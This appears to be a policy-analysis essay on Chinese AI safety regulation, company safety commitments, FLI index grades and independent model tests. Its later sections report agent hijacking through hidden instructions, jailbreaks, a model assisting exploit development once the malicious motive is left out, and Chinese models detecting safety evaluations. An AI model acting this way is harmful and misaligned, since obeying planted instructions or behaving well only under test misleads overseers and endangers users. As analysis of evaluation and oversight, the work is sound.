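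The standard's origins help explain its priorities. TC260 took the phrase "illegal and unhealthy information" from existing rules on online content, which list eleven types of illegal material and nine unhealthy types. The Interim Measures likewise make AI providers responsible as producers of online content. China already had officials and companies experienced in keyword filters and moderation, so extending this system to chatbots was easier than building laboratories to test whether a model can help make a pathogen. This fits Beckert's point that governments prefer rules that suit the institutions they already have.

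### Does the test divert effort from severe risks?

The diversion argument is that labs devote staff, data and evaluation work to a test that every public chatbot must pass. They then apply the methods they share with Western developers, such as refusal training and red-teaming, to the regulator's list of risks, and have less time for dangers that nobody tests for.

The filing totals are good evidence that developers cannot easily avoid the test. There is also good evidence that the test leaves out severe risks. It is much harder to establish how much of a burden the test places on developers.

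The assessment itself takes fairly little work. For a text-only service, the main manual checks cover 4,000 pieces of training data, 1,000 answers and 600 refusal questions. One person spending two minutes on each item could finish in under five weeks, a negligible amount of work for a company the size of Alibaba.

Passing the assessment takes more work. The developer has to filter all its training data and have a reviewer approve every example it uses to teach the model safe answers. It also has to train the people who label the data, employ enough monitors for the size of the service, and repeat the assessment after every important update. But no Chinese developer seems to have published how it divides its staff or budget between content and severe risks. CMLKevin and Sun estimate that each main lab has five to ten alignment staff, which suggests that severe-risk teams are small but doesn't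 show that content work is the reason.

#### When one kind of work displaces another

Economists have a model for this kind of problem. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that rewarding people for work that is easy to measure can draw their effort away from work that is not. In a simple version, a lab chooses an amount of content work $c$ and an amount of severe-risk work $s$. Each unit of content work brings a benefit $r_c$, such as a better chance of being allowed to launch, and each unit of severe-risk work brings a benefit $r_s$. The total cost is $C(c,s)$. If the regulator becomes stricter and $r_c$ rises, the amount of severe-risk work changes by:

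$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial r_c}=-\frac{C_{cs}}{C_{cc}C_{ss}-C_{cs}^{2}}$$

Here $C_{cc}$ and $C_{ss}$ measure how quickly the marginal cost of each kind of work rises as the lab does more of it. The denominator is positive under the usual assumptions about costs, so whether severe-risk work rises or falls depends on the sign of $C_{cs}$, which measures how more content work changes the marginal cost of severe-risk work. If both jobs need the same few specialists, $C_{cs}$ is positive and severe-risk work falls. If tools built for content filtering make severe-risk work cheaper, $C_{cs}$ is negative and severe-risk work rises. Supporters and critics of the diversion argument therefore disagree about the sign of $C_{cs}$, which nobody seems to have measured.

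#### Familiar methods, different questions

How Chinese benchmarks are built is the best evidence that researchers use shared techniques for the regulator's purposes. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek's models for the state-owned telecoms company China Unicom in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*. They began by citing an American study in which DeepSeek-R1 failed to block any of 50 prompts from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. For a Chinese equivalent, they used CHiSafetyBench, which China Unicom researchers had built from the government's list of risks.

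CHiSafetyBench has two parts. The first uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model can recognise risky content in all 31 categories. The second gives the model risky requests in the 17 categories on values and discrimination, the same 17 that the standard's refusal test must cover. Researchers record how often the model refuses, how often it also offers responsible guidance and how often its answer is harmful.

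A Western safety researcher would recognise the method but find the questions less familiar. One asks about sovereignty over Ren'ai Reef, which China disputes with the Philippines, and Zhang and colleagues count DeepSeek-V3's choice as a misjudgement. Every model they tested refused risky questions about values more often than those about discrimination. This may be because developers trained the models harder on values, though subtle discrimination may also be harder to recognise.

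CHiSafetyBench does not represent all Chinese benchmarks. Shanghai AI Laboratory's SALAD-Bench, for example, covers malware and biological harm. CHiSafetyBench also reflects what one state-owned company, China Unicom, considered worth measuring, which may differ from what DeepSeek's staff test before a release.

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, is a less clear-cut example. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* describes a slide report by four people from CAICT and other official bodies. They cite a German research centre's paper on jailbreaks and an international list of security flaws in language models, so they do follow foreign research. Yet CAICT's own benchmark went from including tests for an "appeal for power" and an "inclination for anti-humanity" in April 2024 to reporting only on hallucination, when a model makes things up, in its update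 for the first quarter of 2025.

This is evidence that an institution can read about a danger and still stop testing for it. It is weaker evidence that content security was the cause, because hallucination is mainly a problem of accuracy, which accounts for few of the standard's required questions. CAICT may have chosen that topic because businesses care about it. CAICT also added loss of control and dangerous misuse to its benchmark in 2026, while the content rules were still in force.

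#### Diversion or simply no demand?

Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI all found time to work on detailed AI safety documents when the regulator was involved. Zhipu and MiniMax helped draft the 2024 content requirements, and MiniMax and 01.AI helped draft the national standard. By the end of 2025, none of the three had published the framework it promised under the Seoul commitments.

But this does not prove that content work displaced severe-risk work. The companies may have neglected their promises because nobody enforced them, and might have done so even if China had no content rules. Mistral's case supports this explanation, since it had no filing comparable to China's to prepare and still published no framework.

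Events in 2026 also count against a strong version of the diversion argument. Filings grew quickly that year, yet DeepSeek, Tencent, ByteDance, Z.ai and Moonshot all took visible steps on severe risks. Content duties may have slowed that work without stopping it, because a growing company can hire people for both. These duties explain the labs' work on content better than they explain what the labs had left undone on severe risks. The absence of any binding requirement on severe risks seems at least as good an explanation for that missing work.

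Staff records from before and after each company's first filing would help test the diversion argument. The argument would be much stronger if safety researchers moved to content work and the company did not replace them, but it would largely fail if the company hired a separate compliance team and kept its researchers on safety work.

### Could the same system cover severe risks?

China's content rules could also make severe-risk regulation easier, as the title of Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) suggests. Once a Chinese model becomes as dangerous as the one Anthropic restricted, officials will not need to invent a way to check it before public release, because they already have filing offices, standards committees and companies accustomed to submitting test results. California and New York had much less to build on when they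 created their reporting systems for severe risks.

The legal changes might be small. The Interim Measures already forbid content that endangers national security, and they require government departments to develop rules for different types and grades of service. TC260 could add hacking and weapons to the standard's list of risks in its next version. The omitted passage shows that TC260 has considered the subject before.

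Developers' filtering skills could also carry over to safety work. A lab that runs classifiers over all its training data could add categories for malware or dangerous virology. Moonshot did something similar when it removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. There seems to be no public evidence that it used the same staff or software for this as for its content filters, but its experience with those filters may have helped.

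Chinese developers already test that their models refuse some political questions and still answer others. The same approach would be useful for biological risk too. A model that refuses all questions about viruses is no good to a doctor, so a sensible test would check that it still answers harmless ones.

However, severe risks would need their own, much stricter pass marks. Suppose TC260 added four severe risks with 50 questions each, and a developer kept its bank at 2,000 questions. If the assessor used the whole bank, a model that gave dangerous answers to all 200 new questions and acceptable answers to the rest would score 90% and pass. Averaging makes sense for mildly offensive answers, which each do limited harm, but it makes little sense for nerve-agent recipes.

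Question banks can show whether a model will explain how to attack a computer, but testing whether it can carry out the attack requires a practice network and many hours of expert work. A test for loss of control might have to give the model a long task and check whether it disables its own shutdown script. Officials and companies with years of experience in judging text would have to learn most of this work from scratch, or hire people such as Concordia AI's testers.

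The largest gap in the rules is their scope. The filing system controls which services the mainland public can use, but not what a lab does with a model internally, and foreigners who download open weights don't use the filed service. The Straits Times reports that Chinese developers have promoted open-weight models partly because security teams can inspect and modify them for defensive work. To cover open weights, the government would have to apply the rules to models as well as services, as DeepSeek's own policy does.

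### What tightened in 2026

China's content system added more AI services in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) lists 748 filed services and 435 registered ones at the end of 2025. By October 2026, the CAC's totals had risen by 497 filings and 520 registrations, compared with 446 and 330 in all of 2025. Some of this growth reflects the popularity of AI products, and a longer register does not prove that officials examine each service more strictly.

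The system now also covers new kinds of product. *China TMT*, a bulletin from the law firm Bird & Bird, reported in late 2025 that the CAC was planning measures on services that imitate human interaction. The 133 services that completed filing in September and October 2026 included one such service and three that run on mobile phones. The national standard already required phone-based services to keep safety logs and to update their keyword lists whenever the phone is online. This partly supports the view that officials can extend the system when they want to, although so far they have extended it only to new places where forbidden content might appear.

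China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified, mainly because of rules on labelling AI-generated content and new sector-specific rules. These rules add to the work a company must do before or soon after a launch, but they give it no new reason to test for weapons or loss-of-control risks.

AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary drawing on Bloomberg, reported in November that China was preparing safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, partly because AI might escape human control. Covering development would go beyond the Interim Measures, which apply only once a model is offered to the public. The reports gave no timetable and described no tests. Developers had little reason to act on the 2024 warning about self-copying AI and weapons, because they never had to submit results on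 it. The new standards could change practice more if they require developers to report such results before launch.

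## Are the adopted policies carried out or only displayed?

Decoupling is hard to detect in work on severe risks because outsiders can rarely judge the results. They can still get some evidence from the test results that developers publish, the promises developers keep or drop, and how the models behave when others test them.

Decoupling requires a policy in the first place. A developer that promised nothing and tests nothing may be careless, but it is not decoupled.

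### How often Chinese developers publish results

SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, lists the developers as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The researchers could match published safety results to 31 of the models and found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813. The other 13 presumably came with some safety information but no result for the specific model.

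Only nine of the 31 results were public by the day of launch. Timing matters most for open weights, which a developer cannot recall. A company may have known its results before launch and published them afterwards.

The count would miss any tests that companies ran privately. It also seems to give every release the same weight. Nine companies made 857 releases in under six years, about 95 each, so many of these must have been minor versions. If a company publishes a model in eight sizes and reports a test of only the largest, the count will show seven releases with no reported test. The period also starts in 2021, when few developers anywhere published safety results. A count of flagship models since 2025 would be more informative.

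The 3.6% figure shows that publishing safety results is far from normal practice in China, including among companies that have signed safety promises. It does not show by itself that Chinese developers disclose less than American or European developers, because nobody seems to have made the same count for the latter.

### What the grades measure

The best available comparison across countries is the July 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains. They graded the companies on an absolute standard rather than ranking them against each other. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. It also gave the reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, so that they would not judge Chinese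 companies only by the kind of voluntary documents that American companies tend to publish.

Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each received a C, and Meta a D+ (1.32). Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba (0.87) each received a D-. The three that failed were xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33).

The domain grades are more useful than the overall grades for detecting decoupling. The next table shows them converted to numbers and averaged for the five American and three Chinese developers. Mistral, the only European company, failed every domain except information sharing, where it received a D-.

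| Domain | American average | Chinese average | Gap | American grades | Chinese grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.78 | 0.00 | 1.78 | D- to C+ | All F |
| Safety frameworks | 1.94 | 0.47 | 1.47 | D to B- | F to D- |
| Governance and accountability | 1.60 | 0.23 | 1.37 | F to B | F to D- |
| Information sharing | 2.20 | 0.90 | 1.30 | D to B+ | D- to D |
| Existential safety | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.72 | F to D+ | All F |
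| Current harms | 1.48 | 1.37 | 0.11 | F to B- | D- to C- |

The gap between the countries is wide where reviewers relied mainly on companies' own documents, but it almost disappears for current harms, where they looked at benchmark scores, safeguards and incidents. We would expect this pattern if Chinese developers' models were better than their paperwork suggests.

But the near-tie on current harms has another cause. The reviewers marked American companies down because their products had done a good deal of damage in public. They criticised xAI because people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of minors, and Meta over children's safety. On the benchmarks alone, Anthropic and OpenAI did best, Alibaba did better than the reviewers expected, and DeepSeek and Mistral did badly.

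The risk assessment grades need similar care. The reviewers meant to judge tests that companies had carried out rather than promised, but they could only see the tests that companies reported. The institute concedes that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It also had to assume that official statements were true, so a company would have received credit for tests it described but never ran. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and Z.ai was the only Chinese company that did.

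#### Countries or companies?

American developers also differ a great deal from each other. The gap between the American and Chinese averages of the overall scores is 1.04 points, while Anthropic and xAI are 2.01 points apart. A fairer comparison uses all the scores rather than the two extremes. Statisticians call the share of the total variation that lies between groups *eta squared*:

$$\eta^2=\frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar{x}_g-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

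Here $x_i$ is the score of developer $i$, $\bar{x}$ is the average score, and $\bar{x}_g$ is the average for country $g$, which has $n_g$ developers. The result would be 1 if developers in the same country all had the same score but the countries differed, and 0 if the countries had the same average. For the eight American and Chinese developers it is 0.43, so a little over half of the variation is within countries, nearly all of it among the American developers.

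With only eight companies, the exact figure means little, and replacing xAI with another American developer could change it a lot. But it is hard to describe a single Western standard of safety practice that includes both Anthropic and xAI.

### Were the Seoul promises kept?

Publishing a framework was the easiest of the Seoul commitments for outsiders to check. METR named six of the twenty signatories as having none at the end of 2025, and all three Chinese signatories were among the six. If the failures had fallen at random, the chance of this would have been

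$$\frac{6}{20}\times\frac{5}{19}\times\frac{4}{18}\approx 1.8\%.$$

The Chinese failures therefore probably have a common cause, though it need not be Chinese politics or law. The other three signatories without frameworks are also outside the small group of leading American developers, so a lack of money, staff or public attention could explain all six.

Publishing a framework does not show that a company follows it. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it had put most of the policies, processes and technical safeguards in its framework into operation. The institute describes Meta's progress in the same words, but lists the other three American developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, as still implementing their frameworks two years after Seoul. This may be partly because they keep revising them. Much of this information comes from the companies themselves, which have an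 incentive to overstate their progress.

The index also contains several narrower cases in which practice fell short of policy:

- xAI's framework has danger thresholds, but no procedure connects crossing one to a decision about release. One reviewer called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".
- OpenAI uses a wide range of outside testers, but disclosed that they finished only after its staff had used the model widely for some time. These tests could not have protected anyone from risks inside the company.
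- Meta has a reasonable policy on protecting whistleblowers, but it also enforced an agreement that stopped a critic from disparaging the company.
- xAI promised to keep its *system prompts* (the standing instructions given to a chatbot) public and up to date. The last update the institute found was from December 2025, about half a year before it stopped collecting evidence.

The first two cases resemble the procedures without influence that Ahlawat and colleagues found among responsible AI staff. Meta's case is the closest to a policy adopted only for show, although the staff who wrote the whistleblowing rules may have had no connection to the lawyers who enforced the agreement.

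Z.ai, by contrast, has taken safety measures that its documents don't show. It broke its promise to publish a framework, yet the reviewers credited it with useful preparations for incidents and protections for models used internally. It also delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, as Axios reported, although no published policy required it to.

### Anthropic gives up its pause

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards were not ready for a more dangerous model. In February 2026 it withdrew its promise to pause even if its competitors did not. This is probably the most important safety commitment that a leading developer has withdrawn.

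Anthropic's main reason, besides its ambiguous thresholds, was that a company that stopped alone would fall behind less careful rivals. This argument has some merit, since a pause by one company may only change who builds a dangerous model first. Anthropic also added obligations that outsiders can check more easily than a promise to stop in the future. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who are otherwise critical, credit it with outside reviews of its risk reports and third-party checks on whether it follows its own procedures.

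The critics worry more about the effect on other developers. One reviewer for the index wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel wants developers to promise unconditionally to pause, because if each waits for the others, none has to act. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds the concern that the companies' voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

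The leading companies have since offered a different kind of pause. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced models, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has also said he would support a pause. The institute points out that the offers would take effect only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None of the companies has said what would trigger such a pause, what would end it or who would decide, so the offer does not yet commit them to anything.

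#### Was the old promise for show?

Anthropic rewrote the policy in public and drew considerable criticism, which it could have avoided by leaving the old promise in place and ignoring it. This suggests that people inside the company expected the text to constrain them.

A less charitable reading is that the pledge gave Anthropic credibility for more than two years and helped persuade other companies to write frameworks, and then Anthropic withdrew it as its models were becoming dangerous enough for the pledge to matter. Deciding between these readings requires knowing whether any model was close to a threshold that would have forced a pause under the old rules. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability only two months after the revision. But the first version of the policy was mainly about weapons of mass destruction and autonomous models, so it is unclear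 whether that model would have triggered a pause.

The companies' later conduct slightly supports the more charitable reading. In November 2026, after both companies had weakened their pledges, OpenAI revealed its training pause and Anthropic postponed training its next model. Developers can evidently slow down without having promised to, although a company can more easily shorten a delay it chose than one its published policy requires.

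No outside authority decides whether a developer has kept its commitments. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* concedes that the safeguards on one of OpenAI's releases may well have been robust, but complains that the public had to rely on "a private company grading its own homework". The article argues that nothing would stop Anthropic from doing the same.

### What the models do under test

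Independent tests are better evidence than company documents of whether a policy is carried out, because a well-written policy is not enough to pass them. The results still need careful interpretation, since testers rarely treat models from different countries in exactly the same way.

#### The American government's test of GLM-5.2

On 17 July, NIST (2026), the American government's standards institute, released a study of Z.ai's model by its testing centre, CAISI. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) compares the model with Chinese models from DeepSeek and Moonshot and American ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, but it describes its methods in detail and reports several results in Z.ai's favour.

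One set of tests covered *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, a calendar entry or a document. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software that searches for new attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the American models.

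In CAISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, such as sabotage. Adding a publicly available *jailbreak*, wording meant to get around a model's refusals, often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI set it ten practical tasks in turning software flaws into working attacks, although each task could run to 300 messages. The model seems to have learned to refuse requests that sound malicious rather than work that could be dangerous. Security researchers need the same help for defence, so this isn't simply a failure, but a criminal could also get that help by leaving out the motive.

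All the Chinese models answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American ones did, though GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models.

That comparison measures more than the developers' training, however. CAISI tested the American models with the same filters that protect the public versions. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without filters, because anyone who downloads the weights could do the same. This is a fair way to measure the danger to the public, but a less fair test of whether Z.ai takes biological risk seriously, since Z.ai may filter questions on its own service, which CAISI did not test. The test also understates the danger from downloaded models, because a skilled user can remove the refusals that Z.ai trained into the weights, and CAISI left them in place.

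CAISI also noted that Z.ai had published no results of its own on hacking ability, hijacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2. This is an important example of the pattern in SemiAnalysis's percentages, because GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out.

#### Wide differences within China

TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports jailbreak tests by Holistic AI, a commercial testing company. The tested models are older than GLM-5.2, but they come from more Chinese developers.

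| Model | Developer | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic | 100% |
| MiniMax M2 | MiniMax | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 97% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 87% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | Alibaba | 84% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 42% |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | 32% |

In Holistic AI's test, the two American models average 98.5% and the five Chinese models 69%, a gap of about 30 points. The Chinese models differ by as much as 68 points, and Alibaba's two models by 52. Eta squared is 0.26, so country accounts for about a quarter of the variation. The test included only two American models, both from developers with good safety records, so it cannot show how much American models vary. A model from xAI might have lowered the American average considerably.

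MiniMax's result is the most interesting for decoupling because the company had not kept its Seoul promise to publish a framework, yet its model resisted jailbreaks as well as Anthropic's. The missing framework would have been a very poor guide to how the model behaved. However, resisting jailbreaks is only a small part of what a framework covers, and MiniMax may have trained for it because Chinese regulators also dislike chatbots that users can trick.

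#### Tests by Chinese organisations

Chinese organisations test models for severe risks too. Besides Shanghai AI Laboratory's study of Chinese and Western models, Concordia AI evaluates models independently through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Developers may find it easier to train a model to refuse requests than to make an agent reliably accept being shut down. But decoupling would also produce this pattern, because anyone can see a chatbot refuse a request, while few people see how it behaves during a long, unsupervised task.

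The government-linked tests are less helpful. CAICT withheld most of the names from its 2025 results for fifteen models, so outsiders cannot check whether a particular company's safety work made a difference. ChinAI reports that in 2026 CAICT invited companies to register for a new round in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. A developer that expects a bad result can presumably choose not to register.

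Test programmes can also become ceremonial. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* checked whether Chinese organisations had kept up three safety benchmarks, including one that SuperCLUE launched in September 2023 and one from CAICT. By early 2025, the CAICT benchmark had shrunk to a single topic. The announcement of a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that testing continues.

#### When models recognise a test

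All these results depend on models behaving the same way in tests as in ordinary use. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports Neo Research's finding that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could detect when they were being evaluated. DeepSeek's model wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. According to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026), Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

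A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass its developer's evaluation, which makes good results less reassuring in both countries. Outsiders would learn very little from such an evaluation, even if the developer carried it out in good faith.

### What could the silence mean?

At least seven of the nine developers in SemiAnalysis's count, or their subsidiaries, had promised in December 2024 to red-team their models before every release. They did not promise to publish the results, so their silence breaks no commitment, but it prevents outsiders from finding out whether they did the red-teaming.

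These companies may do the tests and report to a different audience. The Future of Life Institute thinks that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because they deal with regulators through other channels. A Chinese provider already sends the regulator a safety assessment when it registers a chatbot. An American developer has more need to persuade investors, journalists and its own staff, and publishing a system card helps with all three.

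This explains fairly well why results on content are missing, but not why results on severe risks are. The registration test does not require questions about severe risks, and the institute found no binding national rule in China that requires companies to assess the risks of the most advanced models. Chinese officials may still ask for such results in private. If they do not, the government does not hold the missing results either.

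Another possibility is that the companies have little to publish. CMLKevin and Sun's low estimate of alignment staff suggests this, as does the fact that GLM-5.2 will work on software attacks. The institute's reviewers especially criticized Chinese companies that leave the most extreme risks to government guidance, calling this "complete passivity".

But developers do some safety work in private. Z.ai published no hacking results for GLM-5.2 but published them for GLM-5.3 only two months later, so it could run such tests once it saw a reason to. DeepSeek had also reportedly evaluated frontier risks in private by September 2025.

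Decoupling in the strict sense is the hardest of the three explanations to support for most Chinese developers, because they promised so little. It best fits the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments, but "broken promise" may describe them better, because a company that decouples usually has a policy document and doesn't follow it. The American developers have such documents, so they have more opportunity to decouple, and the smaller cases at xAI, Meta and OpenAI suggest that they sometimes do.

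My best guess is that most of the missing Chinese results on severe risks were never produced before 2026, and that a growing share of the more recent ones exist but remain private.

#### Evidence that would settle it

Dated internal records would be the most helpful evidence of whether companies carry out their policies. An outside auditor could use them to confirm which tests a company ran before each release, without revealing dangerous details. The auditor could also check whether a bad result ever led the company to delay or change a model. If results never affect a release, the tests are probably for show, however many there are.

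A new reporting rule would help show which companies already test their models in private. China is reportedly preparing safety standards. If these required test results on weapons and loss of control, companies that had been testing could submit results within weeks, while those that had done little testing would need many months to hire people and build the tests. Illinois's requirement for outside evaluation could reveal similar differences among American developers.

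If companies work mainly for the regulator, independent testers should find that their models do well on forbidden content in Chinese and noticeably worse on biology and hacking. If policies are for show, models from companies that adopt them should improve no more than models from companies without policies over the same period. The test scenarios would need to be realistic enough that the models did not recognise them as tests.

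DeepSeek will be an early case, because its new policy specifies what future model cards must contain. Outsiders will be able to check the card for its next model against those requirements, and independent tests of the published weights could then begin to check whether the company follows the rest of the policy.
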